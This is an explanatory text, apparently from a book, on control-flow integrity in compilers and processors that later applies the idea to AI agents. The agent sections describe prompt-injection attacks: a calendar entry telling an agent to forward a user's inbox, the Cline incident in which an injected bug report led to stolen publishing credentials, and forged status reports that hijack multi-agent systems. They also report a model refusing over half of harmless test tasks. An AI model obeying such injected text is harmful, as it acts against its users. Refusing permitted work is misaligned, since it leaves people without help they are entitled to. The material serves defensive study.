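Control-flow integrity limits an attacker only if a program has the checks built in and the system running it enforces them. Becker and colleagues found in 2024 that all the most common operating systems supported some form of it, but most software on Android phones ran without it. Unlike the 2005 prototype, none of the schemes they found in use rewrites finished programs. Most need the program's source code, so only the vendor can add them to commercial software.

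### LLVM's type-based checks

LLVM's scheme protects forward edges by comparing types. Its C and C++ compiler, Clang, makes a *jump table* for each type signature, with one entry for every address-taken function with that signature. A function pointer holds the address of a table entry, which jumps to the function. In the twelve-function program, `lt`, `gt` and `same_day` would share a table with three entries. Before `sort` calls its comparison function, it checks that the pointer points to one of those entries. For calls to C++ methods, the program checks the object's vtable pointer against a row of bits that marks the vtables allowed for its class.

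*A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) lists seven kinds of check that developers can turn on separately. Four apply to calls, and three apply to conversions of a pointer from one class to another. A program that treats an object as the wrong type may later call the wrong code through it, even though the conversion itself does not transfer control.

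The compiler needs the whole program at once to build the tables, so it postpones part of its work until the linker joins all the files. Developers also have to hide the program's internal function names from other libraries, to ensure that no other library will add or replace functions. Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel (2025) explain in *CFIGHTER* that LLVM leaves out the checks for functions and classes whose names stay visible.

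A call from one library to another needs a different method, because the caller does not have the other library's tables. LLVM's cross-library mode gives each library a function that checks whether an address in that library is a valid target for a given type. The caller looks up which library contains the destination and runs that library's check. Android has used this mode for some components since version 8.1.

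### Control Flow Guard and its successor on Windows

Microsoft released Control Flow Guard in November 2014. It protects only forward edges, and it lets any indirect call reach any address-taken or exported function. The compiler lists these functions in the program file, and Windows turns the list into a bitmap when it loads the program, with two bits for every 16 bytes of address space. Before each indirect call, the program looks up the destination in the bitmap. This lookup is fast but does not check whether the function suits the call.

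eXtended Flow Guard (XFG), the successor to Control Flow Guard, also checks function types. The compiler places a 64-bit hash, computed partly from the function's signature, just before each function, and each indirect call compares that hash with the one it expects. If the calling code contained the expected hash unchanged, an attacker could direct a call to the spot just after it and pass the check. The compiler therefore flips the last bit of the hash in the calling code, and the program flips it back before comparing. Abadi and colleagues described a similar technique in 2005 but left it out of their prototype.

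When the hashes differ, XFG checks the old bitmap and still allows the call if the target has only Control Flow Guard's protection. This lets programs keep using older libraries, but any call can reach any marked function in them.

Becker and colleagues also found a way around XFG. Control Flow Guard leaves some functions out of its bitmap, such as those that unwind the stack after an error, because no program should call them indirectly. These functions still had type hashes, so XFG allowed any indirect call to them that expected the same type. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and expected a fix. They studied preview builds of Windows 11, the only versions that offered XFG at the time, so their account may not match Windows today.

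Neither scheme protects returns. For those, Windows relies on processor features. On recent x86 machines, it uses Intel's shadow stack for programs whose files are marked as compatible, and on Arm it uses signed return addresses.

### kCFI in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel first used LLVM's original scheme and replaced it with *kCFI* in version 6.1. Tolvanen (2022) gives three reasons in the commit message *cfi: Switch to -fsanitize=kcfi*: kCFI does not require analyzing the whole kernel at link time, it has no jump tables, and a function keeps the same address in every kernel module.

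Like XFG, kCFI puts a hash of the function's type just before the function. Cook (2026), in *KCFI Comes to GCC*, shows the check on x86. With new comments, it reads:

```text
    mov   $0xa2aa7ab7, %r10d   # the expected hash, negated
    add   -0x4(%r11), %r10d    # plus the hash stored before the target
    je    ok                   # they cancel out, so the types match
    ud2                        # otherwise, an illegal instruction
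ok: callq *%r11                # make the call
```

If the target's hash is 0x5d558549, adding it to the negated value gives zero in 32 bits, and the call goes ahead. A function of another type, with the hash 0x36b1c5a6, gives 0xd95c405d, and the processor stops at the illegal instruction. The kernel then shuts down, unless its builder chose a setting that only logs a warning. Negating the hash also keeps the original bit pattern out of the calling code, as flipping a bit does in XFG.

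An attacker can still substitute a function with the same signature, as one of the Android exploits by Shehada and Qian's agents did. Since August 2025, LLVM has offered a partial remedy by letting programmers add their own value to the hash, which divides functions with identical signatures into groups. The kernel did not yet use this option in February 2026, according to *Kernel control-flow-integrity support comes to GCC* (Alden, 2026).

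For years kCFI worked only in kernels built with Clang, although many people build Linux with GCC. A kernel developer requested a GCC version in *Bug 107048* in 2022, and Cook posted the first patches in August 2025. In early versions, GCC's optimiser could merge two indirect calls that expected different types, so the check had no single hash to compare against. Cook fixed this by making the check and the call one inseparable operation inside the compiler.

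GCC also has to compute the same hashes as LLVM, because one kernel may combine C code compiled by GCC with Rust code compiled by an LLVM-based compiler. A mismatch would make the kernel treat legitimate calls between the two languages as attacks.

Alden expected the work to appear in GCC 17. Cook sent version 14 of the patches on 16 July 2026, after GCC 16 was released in April, and GCC had still not included them when he presented the work that summer. The kernel is ready for them because, since version 6.18, its control-flow integrity setting no longer depends on a particular compiler.

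### Landing pads and shadow stacks from Intel

Intel processors since the 11th generation include *Control-flow Enforcement Technology*, which has a separate mechanism for each edge.

**Indirect branch tracking** protects forward edges by requiring indirect calls and jumps to land on a marker instruction, called a *landing pad*. If they land anywhere else, the processor raises an exception. These markers closely resemble the label instructions that Budiu and colleagues simulated in 2006, but all landing pads are alike, so an attacker can redirect a call to any function that has one. Compilers can exempt individual jumps, such as those in a `switch` statement whose table of destinations is in read-only memory.

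FineIBT, which Linux has supported since version 6.2, adds type checks to these landing pads. With branch tracking on, an attacker cannot jump past a check at the destination, so the check can safely go at the start of the called function instead of before the jump. The caller puts the expected hash in a register, and the function compares it with its own hash. The program never reads a hash from code memory, which saves time and lets the system make that memory unreadable. kCFI can't run with unreadable code, because its check reads the hash stored before the function.

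The **shadow stack** protects returns. A call instruction writes the return address to both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, and a return instruction compares the two copies and raises an exception if they differ. Ordinary store instructions cannot write to the shadow stack's memory pages, so the hardware version avoids the timing gap and the reliance on hiding the shadow stack that weaken software versions on x86. Most existing programs can use it without recompilation because it changes what ordinary calls and returns do. Only code that unwinds the stack in its own way has to change.

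Linux has offered this shadow stack to ordinary x86 programs since version 6.6, but it has not offered them landing pads. Deepak Gupta, who had worked on landing pads at Intel, wrote in February 2026 that the feature never reached the kernel for ordinary programs, though most Linux distributions compile the markers into their software. In the same mailing-list discussion, Edgecombe, an Intel engineer, still described it as future work (*RISC-V updates for v7.0*, 2026). Until the kernel supports landing pads for these programs, the markers in them have no effect.

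Another gap was that the standard Linux kernel could not yet protect its own return addresses with a hardware shadow stack, as Gupta pointed out in the 2025 conference talk *Kernel control-flow integrity using RISC-V CFI extensions*.

### Signed pointers on Arm

Arm's landing pads, called *branch target identification*, are slightly more precise than Intel's because each one can be set to accept calls, jumps or both. The operating system can turn the protection on for individual memory pages, and the landing pads do nothing on other pages.

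*Pointer authentication* instead stores a short cryptographic code in the unused bits of a 64-bit pointer, which has more bits than the processor needs to address memory. The processor computes this code from the address, a secret key and a context value, and verifies it before the program uses the pointer. The key is in a register that ordinary programs cannot read, so an attacker who can read all of a program's memory still cannot compute a valid code for a false pointer.

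A function protects its return by signing the return address when it starts, with the current stack pointer as the context, and verifying it before returning. This needs no second stack. But the stack pointer often has the same value at different times, so an attacker may be able to copy a signed address and reuse it in another function that runs at the same stack position. A shadow stack would reject the copied address.

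Apple also signs function pointers on its own processors. Becker and colleagues found no other use of pointer authentication for forward edges in practice.

Newer Arm designs add a hardware shadow stack, the *guarded control stack*. Linux supported it for ordinary programs by October 2025, according to *riscv control-flow integrity for usermode* (2025), a set of kernel patches. LLVM also has a software shadow stack for Arm, but like the one Burow and colleagues measured, it protects return addresses only by hiding them.

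### Labels on RISC-V

RISC-V, an open processor design, can check types in hardware. Its landing pads can hold a 20-bit label. The caller puts the label it expects in a register, and the processor compares the two when the jump lands. A compiler can use a shortened hash of the function's signature as the label, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Tracking indirect control transfers on RISC-V Linux*. If the label is zero, the processor skips the comparison, and the landing pad works like Intel's. There are only about a million possible labels, so two different signatures in a large program may occasionally share one.

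RISC-V's shadow stack uses two new instructions, one that saves a copy of the return address when a function starts and another that checks the address against that copy before the function returns. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Shadow stack to protect function returns on RISC-V Linux*, compilers insert these instructions. Programs have to be recompiled to gain this protection, unlike most programs on Intel's processors.

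After almost two years of work, Walmsley, in *RISC-V updates for the v6.19 merge window (part two)*, offered support for control-flow integrity in ordinary programs on RISC-V, but Linux did not include it until version 7.0 (*RISC-V In Linux 7.0 Brings User-Space CFI & Optimized strlen Assembly*). In the last discussion, Torvalds (2026), in *RISC-V updates for v7.0*, complained that every company invents its own acronym for landing pads, and suggested a common setting for control-flow integrity on all processors. The kernel's documentation now describes such a setting, but different processors still use different ones.

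Gupta has also proposed using these features to protect the RISC-V kernel itself. The protection would stay off until an administrator turned it on, even in kernels that include it, because some kernel modules would lack the new instructions.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Edge | What it checks | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM CFI | Forward | The pointer is in the table for its type, or the vtable fits the class | Functions of the same type or class family |
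| Control Flow Guard | Forward | The bitmap marks the destination | Any marked function |
| XFG | Forward | The hash before the function matches | Functions of the same type, plus those with only the older protection |
| kCFI | Forward | The hash before the function matches | Functions of the same type |
| FineIBT | Forward | The call reaches a landing pad, and then the hash matches | Functions of the same type |
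| Intel branch tracking | Forward | The jump reaches a landing pad | Any landing pad |
| Arm branch target identification | Forward | The landing pad accepts this kind of transfer | Any landing pad for calls, or any for jumps |
| RISC-V landing pads | Forward | The jump reaches a landing pad with the right label | Functions with the same label, or any landing pad if labels are off |
| Arm pointer authentication | Backward, and forward on Apple's systems | The code in the pointer is valid | Addresses signed with the same key and context |
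| Intel, Arm and RISC-V shadow stacks | Backward | The return address matches the protected copy | The actual caller |

A program needs one scheme to protect its indirect calls and jumps and another to protect its returns. On an x86 machine, for instance, a Windows program might use Control Flow Guard for indirect calls and Intel's shadow stack for returns.

### How much software uses these schemes?

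Becker and colleagues examined 33 Android system images, which included phones from several manufacturers and Google's generic versions of Android 10 to 14. They searched more than 77,000 files for functions and instructions that each scheme leaves behind. The table shows the percentage of files with each protection in five of the images:

| Image | Programs with LLVM CFI | Libraries with LLVM CFI | Programs with signed returns | Libraries with signed returns |
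|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Android 14 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 39.3 | 22.2 |
| Google Pixel 7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| Vivo V25 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Xiaomi 13 | 47.9 | 65.2 | 94.2 | 92.6 |

The figures for signed returns may be too high, because the researchers counted a file as protected even if only some of its functions used the instructions. Xiaomi's results show that a manufacturer could protect far more than its competitors did. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had almost the same coverage as Google's own software for the Pixel 7.

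Forward-edge coverage was also barely growing. Between generic Android 10 and 14, the share of programs with LLVM's checks rose from 4.9% to 9.3%, while the share of libraries fell from 9.2% to 8.0%. Signed returns spread faster, from none in Android 11 to 39% of programs in Android 14. Hardly any files used LLVM's software shadow stack. The kernel had control-flow integrity on the Pixel, Galaxy S22 and Xiaomi phones but not on the Vivo or the Oppo Reno 8.

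Coverage was much higher on Windows. In a preview build of Windows 11 for x86, 85.7% of program and library files contained XFG's hashes, another 11.7% had only Control Flow Guard, and 2.6% had neither. In a preview build for Arm, 92% of files signed return addresses. Both builds contained Microsoft's own software, so the figures do not show how many other companies had protected theirs.

In a larger study, *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel found a higher figure for Android. They ran their detection tool, SeeCFI, on about 610,000 files from 51 Android and 51 Linux images. In Google's Android images, the share of C and C++ files with forward-edge checks rose from 2.7% before Android 10 to 20.1% in Android 11 and 28.7% in Android 13. Samsung's versions had lower shares, mainly because Samsung added about a third more files and protected few of them.

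The two studies report different coverage for similar phones. Houy and Bartel put it at nearly 29% on Android 13, while Becker and colleagues found protection in 7% of programs and 17% of libraries on the Pixel 7. The teams unpacked the images and identified protected files in different ways, which may explain the gap. SeeCFI also missed up to 17% of protected files in its own evaluation, and such misses would make Houy and Bartel's figure too low. By either count, most files on these phones had no forward-edge protection.

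On desktop Linux, Houy and Bartel found LLVM's checks in 0.22% of files in Debian and 0.08% in Ubuntu in 2022, with no upward trend. The shares were low partly because GCC's own forward-edge checks work only if someone rebuilds the compiler with them enabled. The figures exclude Intel's landing pads, which SeeCFI does not check for. The distributions already compiled landing pads into most of their software, but the pads had no effect there, so the figures fairly reflect how much forward-edge protection was running.

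These measurements are all several years old. The Linux images date from 2022 or earlier. As of September 2023, none of the four major distributions that Becker and colleagues examined had a kernel recent enough for Intel's shadow stack, and none turned on Clang's kernel checks by default. Newer kernels offer more protection, but distributions still have to enable it.

### Why one unprotected library matters

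Suppose the twelve-function program uses LLVM's cross-library mode. The comparison call in `sort` has three permitted targets. If the program also loads a C library built without the checks, LLVM has no list of valid targets inside that library and accepts any address in it. An attacker who corrupts the comparison pointer can then make `sort` call `system` or jump into the middle of any function in the library.

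The library's own indirect calls are a second problem, because nothing checks where they go. An attacker can corrupt one of those instead and jump anywhere, including into the middle of a protected function.

Becker and colleagues found that every protected Android program depended on at least one unprotected library. On the phones they tested, 76% to 88% of the libraries loaded by an average protected program had no checks. The standard C library never had them, and it contains plenty of code an attacker could use. The researchers conclude that control-flow integrity on Android brought almost no security benefit without complete coverage. That conclusion holds for the attacker they assume, who can read memory and so find the C library. A less capable attacker, or one reusing an exploit written for an unprotected program, might still fail.

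Rust can temporarily make this problem worse, because the Rust files in the Android images had no control-flow checks. An attacker who exploits a bug in a program's C code could therefore redirect a call into a Rust library without any check on the destination.

Processor features deal with old libraries in different ways. On RISC-V, Linux relies on the *loader*, the program that brings a program's libraries into memory, to turn on landing pads and the shadow stack once it has established that every library supports them. If the program later loads a library that doesn't, the loader can turn the protection off again for the whole program. A program can lock the setting to prevent this, but then it can't use such libraries. Arm's landing pads can be turned on for individual pages, so the rest of a program can stay protected when it uses an old library, but an attacker can still jump anywhere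 in the unprotected pages.

### What breaks in old code

One reason manufacturers leave the checks off is that they can halt a program nobody has attacked. Suppose a sorting routine expects a comparison function that takes two untyped pointers, and a programmer passes one that takes two pointers to text. C programmers do this often, and it works on most processors. But the signatures differ, so a type-based check halts the program.

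Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues tested how well control-flow integrity works with ordinary software in *ConFIRM* (2019). They identified 20 features of real programs that had caused trouble, such as functions that the operating system calls back, error handling that skips several returns, and code generated while the program runs. They wrote small programs with these features and ran them under 12 implementations. In about 47% of the combinations, the program failed or an attack succeeded.

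The schemes built into compilers (LLVM's, Microsoft's and one for GCC that checks only vtables) caused no crashes at all, but they left many features unprotected:

| Scheme | Tests that ran correctly | Tests that also blocked the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM on Linux, with a shadow stack | 100% | 67% |
| Control Flow Guard | 100% | 59% |
| LLVM on Windows, with a shadow stack | 100% | 57% |
| GCC's vtable checks | 100% | 33% |
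| πCFI | 78% | 67% |
| MCFI | 61% | 50% |

The research systems πCFI and MCFI broke more programs than LLVM did on Linux, and they blocked no more attacks. A compiler has to work for nearly all its users, which may explain why its designers leave a difficult feature unprotected rather than risk a crash. These percentages count features rather than the programs that use them, so they do not measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

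One attack defeated every implementation. In this attack, one thread repeatedly overwrote another thread's return address until an overwrite landed in the brief gap between the check and the return. Xu and colleagues suggested that Intel's shadow stack might prevent this, but they could not test it because the hardware was not yet available.

The SPEC benchmarks, which most researchers use to measure slowdowns, contain few of the operations that control-flow integrity slows. Across the implementations, slowdowns on SPEC had an average correlation of only 0.36 with slowdowns on the ConFIRM tests. A scheme that looks fast on SPEC may therefore be slower on, for example, software that makes many calls between libraries.

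The 2025 guideline by Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues looks at whether the checks are worth this trouble. The researchers compiled four open-source programs with known memory errors under each of LLVM's seven checks and ran public attacks against them:

- **`sudo`**, which runs commands with another user's privileges, had a heap overflow that could corrupt a function pointer. The check on function-pointer calls stopped the attack.
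- **eSpeak NG**, a speech synthesiser, had a stack overflow that did the same, and the same check stopped it.
- **Bento4**, a video library, used memory after releasing it. The attack only crashed the program and did not redirect it, so no check detected it.
- **libxmljs**, which reads XML files, mistook one kind of object for another. No check stopped the attack, because the mistake involved no C++ conversion for LLVM to inspect.

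In Bento4, one of the checks also raised a false alarm in old code unrelated to the error. The researchers left out browser flaws involving just-in-time compilation, which LLVM's checks do not cover. They also note that an attacker might adapt the two blocked exploits. Four examples are too few to estimate how often the checks help, but both successes came from the check on function-pointer calls. The guideline recommends adding protection gradually and suggests starting with this check and the one on virtual methods, as Chromium did.

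The CFIghter tool automates much of the work of adding the checks. It compiles a project with LLVM's protection, restores the visibility of function names that other libraries need, and runs the project's tests. When a check halts a test, CFIghter turns off protection for the function involved and tries again. If that does not help, it exempts the calling function, and then a whole source file.

Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel tried CFIghter on four collections of standard Linux tools. Three passed all their tests without false alarms. The fourth, util-linux, had false alarms in 48 of its 234 tests, most of them from a single file. The tool fixed 46 of the 48 and kept the checks on 89% of the project's indirect calls and jumps. Turning off the checks for the whole of the most troublesome library would have kept them on only 84%.

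These results suggest that much old C code needs only a few exceptions. But the tests ran only about half of util-linux's code, and CFIghter cannot find false alarms in code the tests don't run. A user could later trigger one, and the program would halt as if it were under attack.

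## Why did designers of AI agents borrow the idea?

In an *AI agent*, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through *tools*, such as functions that read a calendar, send an email or run a shell command. An ordinary program's code contains all its possible paths, so a compiler can work out a control-flow graph before the program runs. But an agent's path doesn't exist until the model chooses it, and the model bases that choice on everything it has read, including text from strangers.

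### The agent loop

Most agents run a loop like this one:

```python
context = [system_prompt, user_request]
while True:
    step = model(context)      # the next tool call, or a final answer
    if step.is_answer:
        break
    result = run_tool(step)    # ordinary software carries out the call
    context.append(result)     # the model reads the result next time
```

The *context* is all the text the model receives on each pass. It begins with the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's instructions, and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before choosing its next step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the same cycle with two optional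 steps, in which the agent looks up reference documents or reasons in writing before it acts. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model calls the calendar tool, reads the day's entries and writes the email. But anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text in the calendar. If an entry contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to another address, the model reads it just before choosing its next tool call and may follow it.

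The entry stays in the context, so it can also influence every later choice. Designers can't simply remove this influence, because agents depend on it for much of their usefulness. A coding agent, for instance, has to read an error message before it can fix the error.

Each pass through the loop therefore resembles an indirect transfer, because the software computes its destination (the next tool) from data in memory, and outsiders can write some of that data.

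### Instructions and data in one channel

A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model depart from the instructions of its user or operator. When it makes an agent take harmful actions the user did not ask for, the result is *agent hijacking*. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an "age-old computer security problem", the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

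Buffer overflows exploit a similar lack of separation on the stack, but they depend on a bug in the program. Hijacking an agent doesn't require a bug, because the agent's loop is designed to copy every tool result into the context.

Developers put markers between the parts of a context to show where each came from. But Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the context as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Perplexity (2026), whose agents have millions of users, likewise told US standards officials that agents "change core assumptions around code-data separation".

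The name "prompt injection" comes from *SQL injection*, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. David C warns against relying on this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Researchers train models to give less weight to instructions found in data, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

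The W⊕X rule stops processors from executing data as code. Current language models have no equivalent setting to guarantee that they will never follow a given passage of text as an instruction.

### A hijacked software release

In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the bug reports filed on GitHub, where the company hosts its code. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and include instructions that the model would read. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

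The agent had few permissions on GitHub and could not change Cline's source code. But it shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions of the software. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but the company did not act until he made it public on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

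For about eight hours, installing the tool also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code.

Rizwan explains how an injected title could have exposed the credential but does not document the injection itself. LWN, summarising an account by the website grith.ai, reports that the attacker obtained the credential this way.

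An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read them and perhaps label or answer them, but it doesn't need to run arbitrary shell commands. A check that allowed only the necessary actions would have blocked the first step of the attack, whatever the title contained. Rizwan calls Cline's original arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has removed the agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, without shell access.

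### Limiting what an injection can redirect

Abadi and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the program's data. Agent designers who borrow the idea similarly assume that some injected text will mislead the model, so they restrict the actions that can follow.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take as their guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think a carefully designed system can meet this requirement even when the model inside it remains vulnerable.

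The alternative is to make the model resist injections or to detect injections before the model reads them. Tests suggest that resistance to known attacks doesn't reliably predict resistance to new ones. CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Across five harmful tasks, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

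A later public competition tested 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attack attempts, and at least one succeeded against each model. Some models were much more resistant than others, but the more capable ones were not consistently safer.

Newer models resist attacks in fixed tests far better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for systems of several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the choice of attacks. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks,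 so the low attack success rate against it may not carry over to ordinary use.

Other common defences can also fail. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If the filter is itself a language model, the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, which is harder but still possible. A system can ask the user to approve sensitive actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones.

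Like canaries and randomised addresses, these defences make attacks harder but don't limit what a successful attack can do. David C recommends relying more on safeguards in ordinary software that restrict the system's actions. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Cline's agent could have done only what the stranger who filed the bug report was allowed to do.

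### How the parts correspond

Designers can place such a safeguard between `model(context)` and `run_tool(step)` in the loop, where software can inspect a tool call before executing it. This *tool gateway* corresponds to the check before an indirect jump. The other parts of control-flow integrity have counterparts too:

| In a program | In an agent |
|---|---|
| An instruction | A tool call |
| An indirect transfer | The model's choice of the next tool call |
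| The control-flow graph | The plan, which sets out the permitted tool calls and their order |
| Memory that an attacker has corrupted | Untrusted text in the context |
| The run-time check | The tool gateway |
| Code that the attacker cannot change | A plan and a gateway that untrusted text cannot change |

In the calendar example, the plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. If an injected calendar entry causes the model to try to forward the inbox, the gateway refuses the call because that step isn't in the plan. The gateway can do this without recognising the entry as malicious, just as an ID-check can catch a wrong address in a pointer without tracing how it got there.

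This works only if the agent makes the plan before it reads the calendar. Otherwise the injected entry could influence the plan, which would be like letting an attacker draw the control-flow graph. Even then, the plan doesn't restrict what the email says, so the entry could still change what the boss reads.

A system called ControlValve follows the original idea especially closely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how ControlValve uses a language model to write a control-flow graph of permitted calls, and a plain-language rule for each edge, before the task begins. Ordinary software checks every action against the graph, and a language model then judges whether the action obeys the rule.

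ControlValve also shares a weakness with control-flow integrity for programs. If the model that writes the graph and rules makes them too permissive, the gap stays open for the whole task, as it would with an extra edge in a program's graph.

### Hijacking a system of several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and an *orchestrator* decides which one acts next. One agent might read files, another browse the web and a third run code. The orchestrator relies on their reports, so an attacker who can influence a report may be able to influence which agent acts next.

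Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, define this attack formally. They represent the system as a directed graph (*A*, *C*), where *A* is the set of agents and *C* the set of connections between them. A run of the system produces an *action trace*, a list of actions in which the output of each helps determine the next. In simplified notation, a normal trace and a hijacked one look like this:

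*a*₁ → *a*₂ → … → *aₖ*(*d*) → *aₖ*₊₁ → … → *aₙ*

*a*₁ → *a*₂ → … → *aₖ*(*d*′) → *b*₁ → *b*₂ → … → *bₘ*

Here *aₖ* is the action that reads a document. In the normal run, the document is *d*, and the system continues with the user's task. In the hijacked run, an attacker has supplied *d*′ and specified the actions *b*₁ to *bₘ*. *Control-flow hijacking* in a multi-agent system means using such an input to take over the rest of the trace after the system processes it.

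Unlike the property that Abadi and colleagues defined, this definition does not depend on a graph of permitted paths for the task. The connections in *C* show which agents can follow one another, but an orchestrator may be able to call any of them. A trace can therefore be hijacked without leaving the connections that the system allows, as happens in a program with control-flow bending. To stop this, a defender needs a narrower graph containing only the moves that the user's task requires.

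Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. In their main test, the user asked the system to open a web page that an attacker controlled, and the attack succeeded if the system then ran the attacker's code. They repeated each variant ten times.

The reported success rates averaged 45% to 64% across five set-ups, and one combination of model and orchestrator reached 100%. Simple averages of the figures for individual models are higher, at roughly 49% to 77%. Older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. The models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe current systems.

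The attacks imitated the status reports, such as error messages, that agents use to coordinate their work. An agent that read the hostile page passed the false report to the orchestrator, which trusted it because it came from one of its own agents. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which an attacker gets a component to use authority that the attacker lacks.

Systems using GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when the user asked for it directly, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page tests, depending on the set-up. In some runs, one agent refused to produce the code or marked it as dangerous, and the system executed harmful code anyway. Making each agent more cautious would therefore not have been enough, because the weakness was in how the system chose its next action.

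### Who made the comparison, and how strongly?

The designs came before the comparison with control-flow integrity. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools, and a quarantined one, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described agents that fix their list of tool calls in advance. They wrote that this "acts as a form of 'control flow integrity' protection" and cited three earlier works, by Bagdasarian et al., Balunovic et al. and Abdelnabi et al. They made the comparison in one sentence, where they also wrote that the pattern does not prevent all prompt injections.

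*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term but makes a weaker claim. It cites the 2005 work as "inspiration rather than as a direct theoretical transfer", since assembling a prompt is less formal than executing a program. The gateway it describes ranks the parts of a prompt by authority, from the system prompt down through the developer's instructions and the user's request to any retrieved documents. The gateway then searches the user's request and the retrieved documents for forbidden phrases and for text that imitates a higher rank.

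In the researchers' own test set, the gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests. They acknowledge that a reworded attack might get past it. Despite its name, the system has no graph of permitted actions and does not check tool calls, so it is closer to an input filter than to control-flow integrity.

Peters-Gill and colleagues published a formal definition of control-flow integrity for agents in October 2026. They define an agent's control flow as which tool calls it makes and in what order. A *control-flow plan* is a program, written in advance, that determines every call from the results of earlier calls and computations. A system has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

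A plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may decide which branch the agent takes, but the data cannot add a new one. An attacker who corrupts a value tested in a program's `if` statement has the same limited control. The 2005 definition by Abadi and colleagues lets a developer obtain the graph of permitted paths in any way, but the definition for agents is stricter and requires the plan to depend only on trusted information. Agents need this condition because they typically make a new plan for each request, when an attacker's text may already be somewhere the agent can read it.

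Peters-Gill and colleagues apply this definition to CaMeL, a 2025 system that writes its plan as a Python program. They find that CaMeL gives a single agent control-flow integrity, but they also show that a group of such agents can lack it, because one agent may include untrusted text in the instructions it gives another.

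## How can an agent be held to a plan made before it reads untrusted text?

Many agents write a plan before they act, but the plan doesn't bind them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which one model writes a plan and hands it to an agent that still chooses each step after reading the result of the last. Nothing in the software makes the agent follow the plan, so injected text can redirect the agent. A plan protects an agent only if untrusted text cannot change the plan and ordinary software enforces it.

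Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that meet both conditions. Four of them, from least to most flexible, are the action selector, plan-then-execute, the dual model and code-then-execute. The earlier request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe, shows what is fixed in advance under each design.

### One request, four designs

With an **action selector**, the developer writes every possible action while building the agent, such as "email a day's schedule to a contact". The model reads the request, picks this action and fills in the date and John's name. Ordinary software does the rest. The model never sees the calendar, so an injected entry can't mislead it. This is the closest of the four to control-flow integrity for programs, where the graph also exists before the program runs. But the assistant can do only what its developer foresaw. Beurer-Kellner and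 colleagues think this would lose most of the benefit of having a language model in an assistant that searches a user's files.

With **plan-then-execute**, the model lists the tool calls after it receives the request and before any tool runs:

```text
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

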